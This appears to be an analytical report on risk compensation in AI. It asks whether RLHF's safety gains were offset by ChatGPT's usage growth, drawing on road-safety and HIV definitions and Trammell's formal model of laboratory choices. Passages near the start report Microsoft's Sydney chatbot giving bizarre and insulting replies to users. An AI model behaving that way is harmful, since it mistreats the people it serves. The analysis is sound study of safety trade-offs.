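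His belief about the training came from the writer Gwern Branwen, who suggested that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before it was trained with RLHF and had rushed it out to get ahead of Google. Branwen argued that Microsoft had too little time to build RLHF from scratch, that it never mentioned RLHF in its account of the safety work, and that Sydney repeated itself as models without RLHF do. Simon Willison, a software developer, said the theory matched some of his own suspicions but described it as speculation.

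Later reports partly supported Branwen. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush the release, because the model needed more training and its bizarre answers would take time to reduce. But The New Yorker then reported that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. Branwen suspected that this work came after Sydney's public failures. He also allowed that Microsoft might have used RLHF from the start and done it badly, in which case the comparison would not be evidence about models without RLHF.

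Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it differed from ChatGPT in other ways that could explain its behaviour. It could search the web, where it found posts about its own strangest replies. A Microsoft manager said that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and began continuing the user's side of an argument. Another commenter noted that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA lacked RLHF but did not repeat themselves as Sydney did, and concluded that Microsoft had done its imitation training poorly. Habryka conceded that poor data might be the explanation, but offered to bet that more imitation training alone would leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT.

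Sydney's base model was stronger than ChatGPT's, so Sydney's bad behaviour can't have come from a weak model. This difference counts in Habryka's favour. Sydney is good evidence that a strong model with hurried training can be unfit for public use, but it is weak evidence about what careful imitation training would have achieved.

"Unviable" also seems too strong. Microsoft kept the chatbot available but limited conversations, at one point to five turns each, and began to loosen the limit as it made repairs. When the same manager asked his followers on Twitter whether to raise the limit to six turns, 94% of the 64 who answered wanted more than that. People who follow a Bing manager are hardly typical, but Sydney's reputation had not put these respondents off.

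### Did the product need RLHF's safety gain?

RLHF may have been necessary for a viable product even if its safety gain was not. People might have ignored an assistant that did not understand what they wanted, however polite it was. In that case, RLHF contributed to growth by making the assistant useful, and the fall in harmful replies was incidental. But the safety gain may also have been necessary, if a company can't keep a chatbot that insults people open to the public.

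Habryka's argument relied partly on this second possibility. He said the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they tended to say controversial things, which RLHF could control. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the models were much weaker. A third commenter guessed that RLHF is only slightly better than imitation at producing good answers but much better at avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely based on the bad ones.

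Someone else answered that this depends on the use. That person asked ChatGPT for five answers and kept the best, so a bad answer did little harm. Users who work like this respond mostly to quality, while a company has to worry about the worst reply that someone might post online. The growth could therefore depend on RLHF's safety gain even if no user cared about safety, because without that gain the company would not have opened the service to them, or would have kept it small.

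The growth did not depend on RLHF's safety gain if OpenAI would have been willing to offer a helpful-only ChatGPT in the same free chat box and just as many people would have used it. Nobody tested this in public. The nearest case is Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which Microsoft released despite OpenAI's warning. Its lack of safety later led Microsoft to restrict what people could do with it. This suggests that the safety gain mattered less for launching a chat assistant than for letting millions of people use it freely. But Microsoft was in a hurry to beat Google, and OpenAI might have been more cautious with its own product.

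Only some kinds of safety would have had this commercial value. A screenshot of an insulting reply embarrasses the company at once, but a reply that helps someone commit fraud may never become public, and the user who asked for it got what they wanted. So even if ChatGPT could not have grown without giving fewer offensive replies, its growth need not have depended on any other reduction in risk per use.

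### Growth since 2023

Most of ChatGPT's users arrived long after RLHF did. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, collects the figures that OpenAI has published for weekly users, including these:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
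| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

In early December 2026 OpenAI still gave the figure as over 1.2 billion, and said that more than 100 million people or businesses' staff were paying. The UBS estimate for January 2023 counted monthly users, so it does not belong in the same series. All of these figures count people rather than conversations, so they are an imperfect measure of N, the amount of use. If the average person now uses ChatGPT more than in 2023, N has grown faster than the table suggests.

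About 1.1 billion of the 1.2 billion weekly users have come since November 2023, and the product has changed greatly in that time. OpenAI had already added GPT-4, web browsing and an iPhone app during 2023. In an interview that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published in *OpenAI*, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT, said that people first came mostly for help with writing and code, but over the past year had begun to look up people, places and products and to ask about money and health. He also reported 250 million weekly users of the voice features and 1.5 billion new images a week. The voice and search features did not come from the RLHF done in 2022.

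Price has played a part too. India is ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT के 4 साल पूरे* (2026), with 100 million in February 2026. OpenAI introduced a 399-rupee monthly plan there in August 2025 and promoted it with a free offer. India accounts for 20% of the world's generative AI app downloads but only 1% of the revenue, so many of these users might not have signed up at a higher price.

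RLHF can't by itself explain why ChatGPT's growth has slowed and sped up, because ChatGPT had it from the start. Traffic fell for the first time in mid-2023, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) relayed reports that competition had made OpenAI miss its goal of a billion users by early 2026. Weekly users then rose by 200 million in about two months. RLHF also doesn't explain why people chose ChatGPT over Anthropic's Claude, since Anthropic was already using RLHF before ChatGPT came out.

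RLHF could still have been necessary for all of the later growth, if ChatGPT would have failed without it and no one had found a substitute. If a substitute would have come along soon, the share of users due to RLHF shrinks with time. For example, if a lack of RLHF had delayed ChatGPT's whole history by three and a half months, the gap between its launch and GPT-4's, ChatGPT would have had no users in January 2023, and RLHF would account for all 100 million. At the end of September 2026, ChatGPT would have had the users it really had in mid-June, between 900 million and 1 billion, so RLHF would account for only 17% to 25% of the 1.2 billion.

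## When does growth in use count as offsetting?

Even if RLHF caused a large share of ChatGPT's growth, it seems odd to say that the new users offset its safety gain if they came because the assistant was good, as the company had hoped. Researchers in road safety and HIV prevention have faced the same difficulty, and they disagree about which changes in behaviour to count against a safety measure. Some count changes that the people behind the measure did not intend. Others count only changes that people made because they thought the risk had fallen. The broadest approach is to count any change that adds to total harm, whatever the cause. These criteria of intention, mechanism and outcome mostly lead to the same conclusion about seat belts, but they lead to different conclusions about RLHF.

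### Intention

The OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990) reviewed how road users respond to safety improvements. It defined behavioural adaptation as behaviour that follows a change to the road traffic system and was "not intended by the initiators of the change". Pfafferott explains in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* that the expert group behind the review preferred this term to "risk compensation" because the psychologist Gerald Wilde had developed his theory of risk compensation into the stronger theory of risk homeostasis. The group agreed that drivers respond to safety measures, but it wanted a term that did not commit it to Wilde's theory of why they do.

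This criterion works well when the initiators want only safety. A government that requires seat belts does not want faster driving, so any that follows is unintended. The criterion works less well for products that people buy for several reasons. Pfafferott describes a German survey that ranked 70 types of car by accident rate, allowing for mileage. Fast, sporty cars had some of the highest rates, despite their good equipment for avoiding accidents. The OECD group listed the combination of such equipment with sporty design as a proven case of harmful adaptation. But the makers of a sports car surely intend people to drive it fast, so on a literal reading of the OECD's definition the fast driving should not count.

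With RLHF it is also hard to say who the initiators were. Christiano's reasons for working on it had little to do with selling a product. In his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He wanted to show that it could work so that people would take up harder problems, such as what to do when human judges can't tell whether an AI's actions are good. His team later refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe led a group that split off to apply it there. That group presumably aimed partly to increase use.

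Even one person's aims can be hard to establish. Christiano believed John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Habryka thought Schulman had a safety motive, and guessed he would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano thought Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good anyway.

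The extra conversations therefore count as offsetting if the initiator is Christiano, but not if it is a product team that wanted them. A company could reduce its measured offset without preventing any harmful replies by announcing in advance that it hoped for growth.

The criterion also counts some changes that do no harm. Chen and Terken (2023), in *Driving Behaviour and Changing Behaviour*, give the example of drivers who respond to a safety measure by switching to public transport. This may be unintended, but it hardly offsets the measure's benefit. *Behavioural Adaptation*, on the road safety website Brain on Board, avoids the problem by defining the term to cover only unintended behaviour with negative consequences for safety. It still leaves open whose intentions matter.

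Rämä and Kulmala (2013), in *Definition of Behavioural Adaptation*, concluded that parts of the OECD's wording needed to change after 20 years of research on intelligent transport systems. A revised definition covers whatever drivers and other travellers do after interacting with a change, beyond the behaviour that its initiators "specifically and immediately targeted". This definition is much broader when applied to RLHF. The training directly targets the model's answers, making the ones people prefer more likely. Increased use is a later effect, even if the company hoped for it. So on a strict reading, all of the growth counts, and it no longer matters whether Christiano or a product team was the initiator. But this includes people who came only because the answers were good, so we can't use the revised definition to tell whether anyone responded to safety.

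### Mechanism

Martens and Jenssen (2012), in *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance*, also describe adaptation as unintended, but they explain why it happens. Drivers change their behaviour when they think a system has increased the safety margin and they see some advantage in the change, such as getting home sooner. Under a mechanism criterion, this explanation becomes part of the definition, so growth in use counts as offsetting only if lower perceived risk caused it.

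People can't respond in this way to a safety measure they don't know about. Chen and Terken mention the collapsible steering column, which makes a crash less harmful but may never be noticed by the driver. Pfafferott reports a similar condition from the OECD group, which also thought drivers were more likely to adapt when they get direct feedback on what the measure does. Someone who chats with an assistant every day will soon notice that it has stopped being rude, but will probably never learn that it has become less willing to help strangers commit fraud, so a response to that second improvement would have to come from the developer.

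The criterion has to include perceived risk, because "people responded for their own reasons" is too broad. Summala, in *Hierarchical model of behavioural adaptation and traffic accidents*, defines adaptation as a driver's tendency to react to changes in the traffic system in accordance with the driver's motives. Applied to AI assistants, this definition would cover a student who signs up for a better assistant to get help with an essay, just as it covers a driver who speeds up after getting better brakes.

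People can also take more risk without believing that anything has become safer. Riess, Achieng' and colleagues (2010), in *When I Was Circumcised I Was Taught Certain Things*, distinguish risk compensation from disinhibition, in which something weakens a person's restraint but does not change the danger. Their example is alcohol. A rival's launch could have a similar effect on an AI company. If the company releases a model early because it fears losing customers, total harm may rise, but the company is not responding to greater safety.

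The economist Philip Trammell applied the mechanism criterion to RLHF in 2024. He suggested that RLHF may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models, which he said was arguably an example of risk compensation. He did not claim to know whether the effect was large. In a footnote, he distinguished it from the possibility that RLHF itself led to more advanced capabilities.

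The two possibilities differ in what would have happened without the safety gain. In Trammell's example, the developer could still have released the stronger model but would have considered it too risky. In his footnote, the stronger model would have come later or not at all, even if the developer had ignored the risk. RLHF could have both made a model better at following instructions and made its developer less nervous about releasing it, but only the second effect is risk compensation.

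Releasing a model with added safeguards does not show that the safeguards changed the developer's decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models in 2025 with extra precautions, such as input and output filters, to stop the models from answering harmful questions about weapons. Such a release is risk compensation if the developer would have held the model back without the filters. If it would have released the model anyway, the filters are an ordinary safety gain.

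The mechanism criterion can greatly reduce the estimate of risk compensation. In the invented example used earlier, use doubled to 2 million conversations, and the extra million added back 400 harmful replies, or 67% of the expected fall of 600. If three quarters of that growth came from a better product and one quarter from lower perceived risk, only 250,000 of the extra conversations count as risk compensation. At 4 harmful replies per 10,000, they add back 100, or about 17% of the expected fall. The other 750,000 add back 300, or 50%, and the assistant still gives 800 harmful replies in total.

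This calculation assumes that each extra conversation had only one cause. If all of them required an assistant both safer and better, compensation by mechanism would be the full 67%. If either improvement alone would have been enough, the extra conversations would have happened without the safety gain, and the figure would be zero.

The criterion also depends on beliefs, which usage figures don't record. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina discuss this problem in *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), which concerns PrEP, a drug people take to avoid catching HIV. A proper test would compare people who believe the drug protects them with people who believe it does not, but misleading people about this would be unethical. They complain that researchers instead often treat any change in sexual behaviour as risk compensation.

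Researchers can sometimes test for risk compensation without asking people about their beliefs. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* predicted that people would stand closer to someone in a mask. The researchers could test this by watching what people did, because a mask changes little about a conversation except the risk, though it may also make the other person harder to hear. RLHF changes much more than the risk, so comparing how people use an assistant before and after RLHF would not be enough.

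People can also be wrong about safety. If they trust an assistant more because it sounds confident, they may take more risk even if it is no safer. They are responding to lower perceived risk, but there is no safety gain to offset. Christiano discusses a related objection, that RLHF gives developers a "false sense of security" by hiding problems they would otherwise fix more deeply. He doubts it because he thinks that without RLHF, developers who ran into such problems would have used some other superficial fix.

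If the objection is right, RLHF leads developers to do less other safety work. Trammell calls this crowding out, and reserves "risk compensation" for cases where safety work leads a developer to choose more capability or wider deployment. The distinction helps establish what a developer did, but both responses can offset a safety gain.

### Outcome

Riess and colleagues quote Pinkerton's definition of risk compensation as any change in behaviour that acts to offset a reduction in risk. The definition requires no particular belief or motive. Applied to RLHF, it counts all growth in use that leaves total harm higher than if use had stayed the same, so it gives the full 67% in the invented example.

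Researchers can easily slip from a definition based on mechanism to a broader one. Because circumcision cuts a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by about 60%, Riess and colleagues interviewed 30 circumcised men in Kisumu, Kenya. They defined risk compensation as an increase in risky behaviour attributable to this known protection. But when they sorted the interviews, they applied the label to any increase in sexual partners or fall in condom use, a description that fitted five men. Circumcision is a joint technique in much the same way as RLHF, with benefits besides safety. Men in the study also said that it had made condoms easier to use, reduced cuts during sex and let them have more sex. A man might therefore change his behaviour after the operation for reasons unrelated to HIV.

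The outcome criterion wrongly counts growth unrelated to the safety measure, such as growth from a price cut in the same month. The new users' conversations carry risk, but it would be misleading to call those conversations a side effect of the safety work.

It can also go wrong if it covers only one product. Suppose that the extra million conversations in the example all came from a rival assistant that gives 10 harmful replies per 10,000. Before the change, each assistant had 1 million conversations, and together they gave 2,000 harmful replies. Afterwards the rival has no users, and the safer assistant gives 800. If nobody had switched, the total would have been 1,400. The growth therefore doubled the reduction in harmful replies, from 600 to 1,200, although counting only the safer assistant would suggest that it offset two thirds of the reduction. Chen and Terken describe the reverse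 for roads, where speed limits can make a residential area safer by sending its traffic, and some of its danger, elsewhere.

### Four kinds of change

The table shows how the criteria apply to four changes that could follow RLHF, assuming that the new use carries some risk and does not replace something riskier.

| Change | Does it count by intention? | By mechanism? | By outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
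| More people use the same assistant because it is better | Only if the initiators did not want growth | No | Yes |
| A company releases a model it had held back | Only if the initiators were not aiming for a release | Yes, if added safety changed the decision | Yes |
| Users check outputs less because they trust them | Usually | Yes, if they trust them because errors are rarer | Yes, if more errors get through |
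| New buyers come because offensive outputs are rare | Only if the initiators did not want these buyers | Hard to say | Yes |

A company may do safety training on a model it had held back precisely so that it can release the model. If intended growth in use does not count as offsetting, this release is excluded, which is strange because it is the clearest example of a developer taking more risk when something has become safer.

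Reduced checking can offset a safety gain even if use does not grow. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers contain an error and users catch 80% of these, so 2 errors get through. Training then cuts the errors to 4. If users kept checking as before, 0.8 would get through. But they have come to trust the assistant and now catch only 40% of its errors, so 2.4 get through, more than before the training. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a close parallel. Chen and Terken note that drivers can rely on it so much that they react more slowly to hazards.

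It is less clear that these users have decided to take a risk. Some will have noticed that errors are rare and concluded that checking is no longer worth the time, which is the reasoning Peltzman attributed to drivers. Others will have stopped paying attention. Both groups trust the assistant because it has been reliable, so both seem to count as offsetting when judged by mechanism. Checking less because the prose has become more fluent does not count, even though it may let just as many errors through.

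The buyers who come because offensive outputs are rare are the hardest to classify. A bank might refuse to put a chatbot on its website while the chatbot insults one customer in 10,000, but buy it when the figure falls to one in a million. The bank is responding both to lower risk, since it was afraid of insulting its customers, and to a better product, since politeness is a large part of what it wants from a chatbot. With the other three changes, we can at least imagine improving safety without improving the quality that attracts people, or the reverse. We can't do that here, because safety is itself the quality the bank is buying.

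There is a good case for counting the bank's use of the chatbot as offsetting. The bank faced no risk from the chatbot before and accepts some now because the chatbot has become safer. Trammell makes a similar point about aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total than there are now. Today's passengers fly because planes became safer, so it would be strange to leave them out of a theory of how people respond to safety.

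But if we count every such buyer, we will find risk compensation wherever a safe product sells well, and the theory will add little to the observation that people buy more of what they like. People can also want a product because it makes them safer and not take more risk once they have it. Rojas Castro and colleagues describe interviews in which PrEP replaced people's constant worry about HIV with a feeling of safety, and in which the changes were more emotional than behavioural.

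The bank's case becomes somewhat clearer if we ask which risk has fallen. Suppose the 10 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations in the running example were 8 insults and 2 pieces of dangerous advice. Training cuts the insults to 2 and leaves the dangerous advice at 2, for a total of 4. Buyers notice that insults have become rare, and use doubles to 2 million conversations. Insults fall from 800 to 400, so the buyers keep much of the improvement they paid for, while dangerous advice rises from 200 to 400. The total is again 800, but dangerous advice increased because people used the product more in response to the drop in insults. Even if insults are a matter of product quality, the growth in use has made another harm worse, and the people who suffer it may not be the ones who valued politeness.

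### Which criterion to use

Mechanism is the right criterion for explaining behaviour. In the version of the running example where three quarters of the growth came from a better product, a test of risk compensation theory should count only the remaining quarter, which gives an offset of about 17% rather than 67%.

Outcome is better for forecasting harm. A hospital that treats people who followed dangerous advice needs to know how many to expect, and that number does not depend on why other people signed up. But to find out what the safety training achieved, a forecaster should compare the current harm with the harm that would have occurred if the developer had made the same product improvements without the training. The assistant would still have attracted the 750,000 conversations that came from better answers, for a total of 1.75 million. At the old rate of 10 per 10,000, it would have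 given 1,750 harmful replies. With the safety training it gives 800, so the training has prevented 950 harmful replies, although the total has fallen by only 200 since before the changes.

Intention matters most for assigning responsibility, because we usually judge people partly by what they were trying to do. A company that aimed for 2 million conversations and knew that some would do harm is more responsible for that harm than a researcher who wanted to make AI safer and did not foresee a popular product. This is true even if intended growth is not behavioural adaptation.

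## What does a model predict when a safety technique also raises the product's value?

By the mechanism criterion, growth is risk compensation only if the developer would have held back without the safety gain. We can't test this by rerunning the launch of ChatGPT, but we can work it out for a hypothetical developer with a simple model. Trammell (2024) describes such a model in *Notes on risk compensation*, for a single AI laboratory whose system might cause a catastrophe. In this model, under fairly plausible assumptions, work that makes the system safer makes a catastrophe more likely. The model has no variable for product quality, so we need to add one to represent RLHF.

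### One laboratory's choice

The laboratory chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely the laboratory deploys it, or both. S is the amount of safety work. The system either turns out to be safe or causes an existential catastrophe, which kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. Trammell calls the safe outcome survival and gives it the probability exp(−C/S). With S = 4, raising C from 2 to 4 lowers the probability of survival from 61% to 37%.

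If everyone survives, the outcome is worth C + k to the laboratory. A catastrophe is worth zero, so k is the value of life without the system, compared with a catastrophe. It is positive for anyone who would rather have no AI than be killed by it. The laboratory therefore maximises

expected value = exp(−C/S)(C + k)

A little more C makes survival more valuable but less likely. To find the best C, differentiate with respect to C and set the result to zero:

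exp(−C/S) − (1/S) exp(−C/S)(C + k) = 0

Dividing by the exponential leaves C + k = S, so the laboratory chooses

C = S − k

or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Putting this back into exp(−C/S) gives

survival probability = exp(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, and survival becomes less likely. With k = 2, for example:

| Safety work (S) | Laboratory's choice (C) | Probability of survival |
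|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 72% |
| 4 | 2 | 61% |
| 6 | 4 | 51% |
| 10 | 8 | 45% |
| 20 | 18 | 41% |

Survival keeps falling towards 37% (1/e). If k is zero, survival is 37% at every level of S, so the laboratory exactly offsets safety work. Safety work improves survival only if k is negative, which means the laboratory thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe.

Safety work backfires here because the laboratory responds by raising C by a larger proportion than S. A little more C raises the value of survival at the proportional rate 1/(C + k) and lowers its probability at the proportional rate 1/S. The laboratory increases C until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k equals S. If S doubles from 4 to 8, C + k must also double from 4 to 8. Since k stays at 2, C triples from 2 to 6, and the probability of survival falls from 61% to 47%.

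We can work out the offset share here too, using the chance of a catastrophe as the harm. At S = 4 the chance is 39.3%. Raising S to 6 would have cut it by 11.0 percentage points if C had stayed at 2. But C rises to 4, which adds 20.3 points, so the offset share is about 185%.

The laboratory is better off by its own standards. Its expected value rises from 2.4 to 3.1 because the larger payoff outweighs the lower chance of survival. Trammell compares safety work to a farming technique that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper who buys carrots and potatoes might spend the savings on more of both, or switch from potatoes to carrots. Safety work similarly lets the laboratory add capability at less risk. When S rises by half, the laboratory can raise C by half without lowering its chance of survival. If k is positive, it raises C further and accepts a lower chance of survival.

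The size of the effect depends on the formula for survival. One commenter on the post objected that some uses of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, whereas exp(−C/S) falls as soon as C rises above zero. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is still completely safe. He also tried the formula 1 − C²/S, in which small increases in C from zero add almost no risk. With this formula, when k is zero, survival is 67% at every level of S, so the laboratory still offsets safety work exactly. When k is 2, raising S from 4 to 6 lowers survival from 88.9% to 86.6%, a much smaller loss than under exp(−C/S).

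He claimed too quickly that all his results also hold for another formula, S/(C + S). Under this formula, once S is greater than k, the laboratory's expected value always rises with C, so the laboratory has no best choice of C unless something else limits it. If there is a limit, the laboratory jumps from C = 0 to that limit as soon as S passes k, and any further safety work simply makes survival more likely.

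### Crowding out and delay

In Trammell's main model, the laboratory does no safety work itself. He first considers a fuller version, in which outsiders do some safety work and the laboratory then chooses both C and how much safety work to add. The laboratory may offset the outsiders' work by raising C, which is risk compensation, or by doing less safety work of its own, which he calls crowding out. Suppose the laboratory was doing 4 units of safety work and cuts this to 2 when outsiders contribute 2. S is still 4 and survival is still 61%, so the outsiders' work has achieved nothing, even though C has stayed at 2. Trammell leaves crowding out of the main model to show how much damage risk compensation can do alone.

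RLHF doesn't fit his division between outsiders and the laboratory, because AI developers did much of the work on it. But C = S − k holds no matter who did the safety work, as long as S is fixed before the laboratory chooses C.

The order of events matters more. If the laboratory has already fixed C at 2 when S rises from 4 to 6, survival improves from 61% to 72%. Survival drops to 51% only once the laboratory has had time to build or release something more capable. Trammell thinks real cases fall between these extremes, with a lag before the response. Anyone who measured a safety technique's effect during that lag would find that it had worked.

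### Adding product quality

Trammell assumes that the value of survival does not depend on S, so the laboratory cares whether the system turns out to be safe but not how much work went into making it safe. The assumption is reasonable for a seat belt but wrong for a joint technique like RLHF, which also raises the product's value. Safety is even hard to separate from product value. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats safety as an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent.

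The following extension is this report's own illustration and not part of Trammell's work. Let q stand for product quality, so that survival is worth qC + k. A system of the same capability and reach is then worth more to the laboratory if it gives better answers. C keeps the units it had before quality improved, and the risk still depends only on C and S. The laboratory maximises

expected value = exp(−C/S)(qC + k)

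Setting the derivative to zero gives qC + k = qS, so

C = S − k/q

and survival has the probability exp(−(1 − k/(qS))). Suppose again that k = 2, and start from S = 4 and q = 1. A safety technique could raise S to 6, a product improvement could raise q to 2, and a joint technique could do both.

| Change | S | q | C | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 2 | 61% |
| Safety alone | 6 | 1 | 4 | 51% |
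| Quality alone | 4 | 2 | 3 | 47% |
| Both | 6 | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Safety alone, with C held at 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 72% |

Improving quality alone causes more harm here than improving safety alone, even though C grows less, because each unit of C stays as dangerous as before. None of that harm is due to risk compensation, since the laboratory increases C because the product is worth more, and would do so even if it knew that the risk had not changed.

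With the joint technique, C rises by 3 units. Safety accounts for 2 of them and quality for 1, whichever improves first. Survival falls by 17.2 percentage points, and safety's share of that fall depends on the order. Safety accounts for 9.3 points (54%) if it improves before quality, but only 3.8 points (22%) if it improves afterwards.

The same difficulty arises in other models with more than one cause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that race both because each wants to win a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the main case, removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

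For RLHF, the question is usually what the safety improvement achieved given that the product also got better. This means comparing the last two safety levels at the higher quality (q = 2), where raising S from 4 to 6 lowers survival from 47% to 43%. Safety work still backfires, but less than at the lower quality. The offset share falls from 185% to 128%, and it approaches 100% as quality improves further.

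This happens because quality, q, and safety work, S, affect survival only through their product, qS. Doubling either one lets the laboratory obtain twice as much value at the same risk, which makes it willing to take more risk. Starting from 61%, survival falls to 47% in both cases, although C rises to 3 when quality doubles and to 6 when safety work does. So no one could tell from a complete record of catastrophes across many such laboratories which improvement they had made.

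A record of C alone would not show how much of the growth is risk compensation either. If C rises from 2 to 3, the laboratory may have done more safety work (S = 5), in which case all the growth is risk compensation and survival is 55%, or it may have doubled quality, in which case none of it is and survival is 47%. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to measure the system's safety at a fixed level of C.

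When k is zero, quality has no effect on C. The laboratory's expected value becomes q exp(−C/S)C, and multiplying the value of every option by q does not change which is best. A better product therefore encourages risk only if it raises the value of going further relative to what the laboratory already has. This happens when k is positive, because each unit of C is worth more while k is worth the same as before. If the technique also doubled k, perhaps by improving products that were already completely safe, the laboratory would choose the same C as before.

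### Developers with no restraint

In the model so far, only danger stops the laboratory from raising C forever. In reality, more capable systems cost more to build and run, and the laboratory eventually runs out of customers who will pay for them. Trammell therefore adds an upper limit, the C that the laboratory would choose if safety were no concern. Restraint is the gap between this limit and the C the laboratory actually chooses.

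If k is 2 and the limit is 4, raising S from 4 to 6 takes C from 2 to the limit and lowers survival from 61% to 51%. C cannot rise further, so as S continues to increase, survival recovers to 61% at S = 8 and reaches 72% at S = 12. Trammell expects this fall and recovery to be typical when k is positive and C has a limit. He gives aeroplanes as an example of the recovery. Passengers would gain very little from reckless flying, so once planes were safe enough to be widely used, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight. He suggests that heroin is at the other extreme. If it became as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use it that it would kill more people than alcohol does.

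A developer at the limit is not holding back, so a safety gain can't lead it to take more risk. A better product can still lead it to grow, because better answers attract more paying customers, which raises the limit. When a technique improves both safety and the product, all of the developer's growth therefore comes from the product improvement.

Such growth can look exactly like full risk compensation. Suppose a laboratory has S = 12 and a limit of 4, so that C = 4 and survival is 72%. A joint technique raises S to 18, doubles quality and moves the limit to 6. C rises to 6, and survival is still 72%. The offset share is zero, because the laboratory would also have chosen C = 6 with the better product and no extra safety work, and survival would then have fallen to 61%. An observer who saw C grow by half while the risk stayed the same might wrongly conclude that the laboratory had used up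 the whole safety gain.

Trammell found it implausible that the response to safety would stop abruptly at the limit of capability. Near that limit, a little more capability adds almost no value, so even a laboratory that cares only slightly about catastrophe will give it up for a little more safety. This restraint and risk compensation are probably never exactly zero, but both can be too small to matter.

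A commenter who liked the post worried that casual readers would assume AI developers were restrained. The commenter saw little sign of "meaningful restraint" in 2024 and thought developers might continue at nearly full speed until they succeeded or caused a disaster. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought there was a good chance that this would change. A developer whose next system offered enormous benefits but carried a large risk of catastrophe would have a reason to hold back, and extra safety work would then weaken that reason. Finding out whether developers have held back in practice requires evidence about their decisions.

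If developers were holding back almost nothing when RLHF arrived, any growth it caused came entirely from its product value. If they were holding back a great deal, some of that growth could be risk compensation, but the model provides no way to work out how much from usage figures.

### Competition between developers

Trammell models a laboratory without rivals, whereas *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model in which several developers compete. Each developer faces a curve showing the best performance it can get at each level of safety, and it can get higher performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But each developer also wants to beat its rivals, and it can now raise performance without taking more risk than before. Modeling Cooperation,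 the group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition can use up the whole safety gain this way.

Total risk can rise in this model, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. Trammell takes the possibility much more seriously, because the laboratory in his model more than offsets safety work whenever k is positive and C is well below its limit. He still thinks compensation is probably only partial in most real cases, since developers are often near that limit and take time to respond.

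The competitive model also has a limit, the performance boundary, beyond which higher performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers who care little about safety will already be at this boundary, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Developers who care somewhat more may stop short of it, and a small safety improvement can then leave risk unchanged because they use it to increase performance. Total safety starts to rise once safety is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when developers care least about safety.

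Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out safety work that leads researchers to technologies that push the boundary outwards. This omission is minor for most safety techniques, but it excludes the case that matters for RLHF. The group says that some risk compensation would occur if the boundary moved, though probably less than when developers are far from it. "Risk compensation" seems the wrong name for this, because a developer already at the boundary would move just as far with it if the new technology had made nothing safer. The effect is a capabilities externality, like the rise in the limit from 4 to 6 in the earlier example.

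*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to modelling a joint technique. In its model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and a parameter θ sets how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance rises. θ can be negative, which could happen when the market rewards only safe systems. For example, few people would buy an unsafe self-driving car, even if it performed well.

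The sign of θ can reverse the effect of growth. Suppose that safety and performance each increase with the square root of the computing used for them, and that a developer doubles both amounts. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. If θ is −1, they double. But in this model, only performance helps a developer win customers from its rivals. A negative θ therefore describes performance gains that also improve safety. With RLHF, by contrast, the safety gain may itself have attracted customers, such as the bank that wanted a polite chatbot.

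Competition also changes how far developers go before they stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could end both businesses. A firm with no rival continues until the proportional gain in profit from a little more research equals the added risk of disaster. Trammell's laboratory follows the same rule, and if profit is proportional to C + k and the risk per unit of research is 1/S, the rule again gives C = S − k. When two firms compete, the leader goes at least as far as a firm with no rival would. A better product would change where either firm stopped only if it made further research more profitable compared with stopping. Doubling profits at every level of technology would have no effect, because the rule depends only on proportional gains.

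In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment while a safe level of capability rises steadily. The firms face no danger while they stay at or below this level. If both race at full speed, faster safety progress cannot make them speed up, so it reduces the danger. If both instead keep pace with the safe level, faster safety progress speeds up capability growth by the same amount, but the risk remains zero. A developer can therefore match safety progress one for one without causing any of the harm that the word "offset" suggests.

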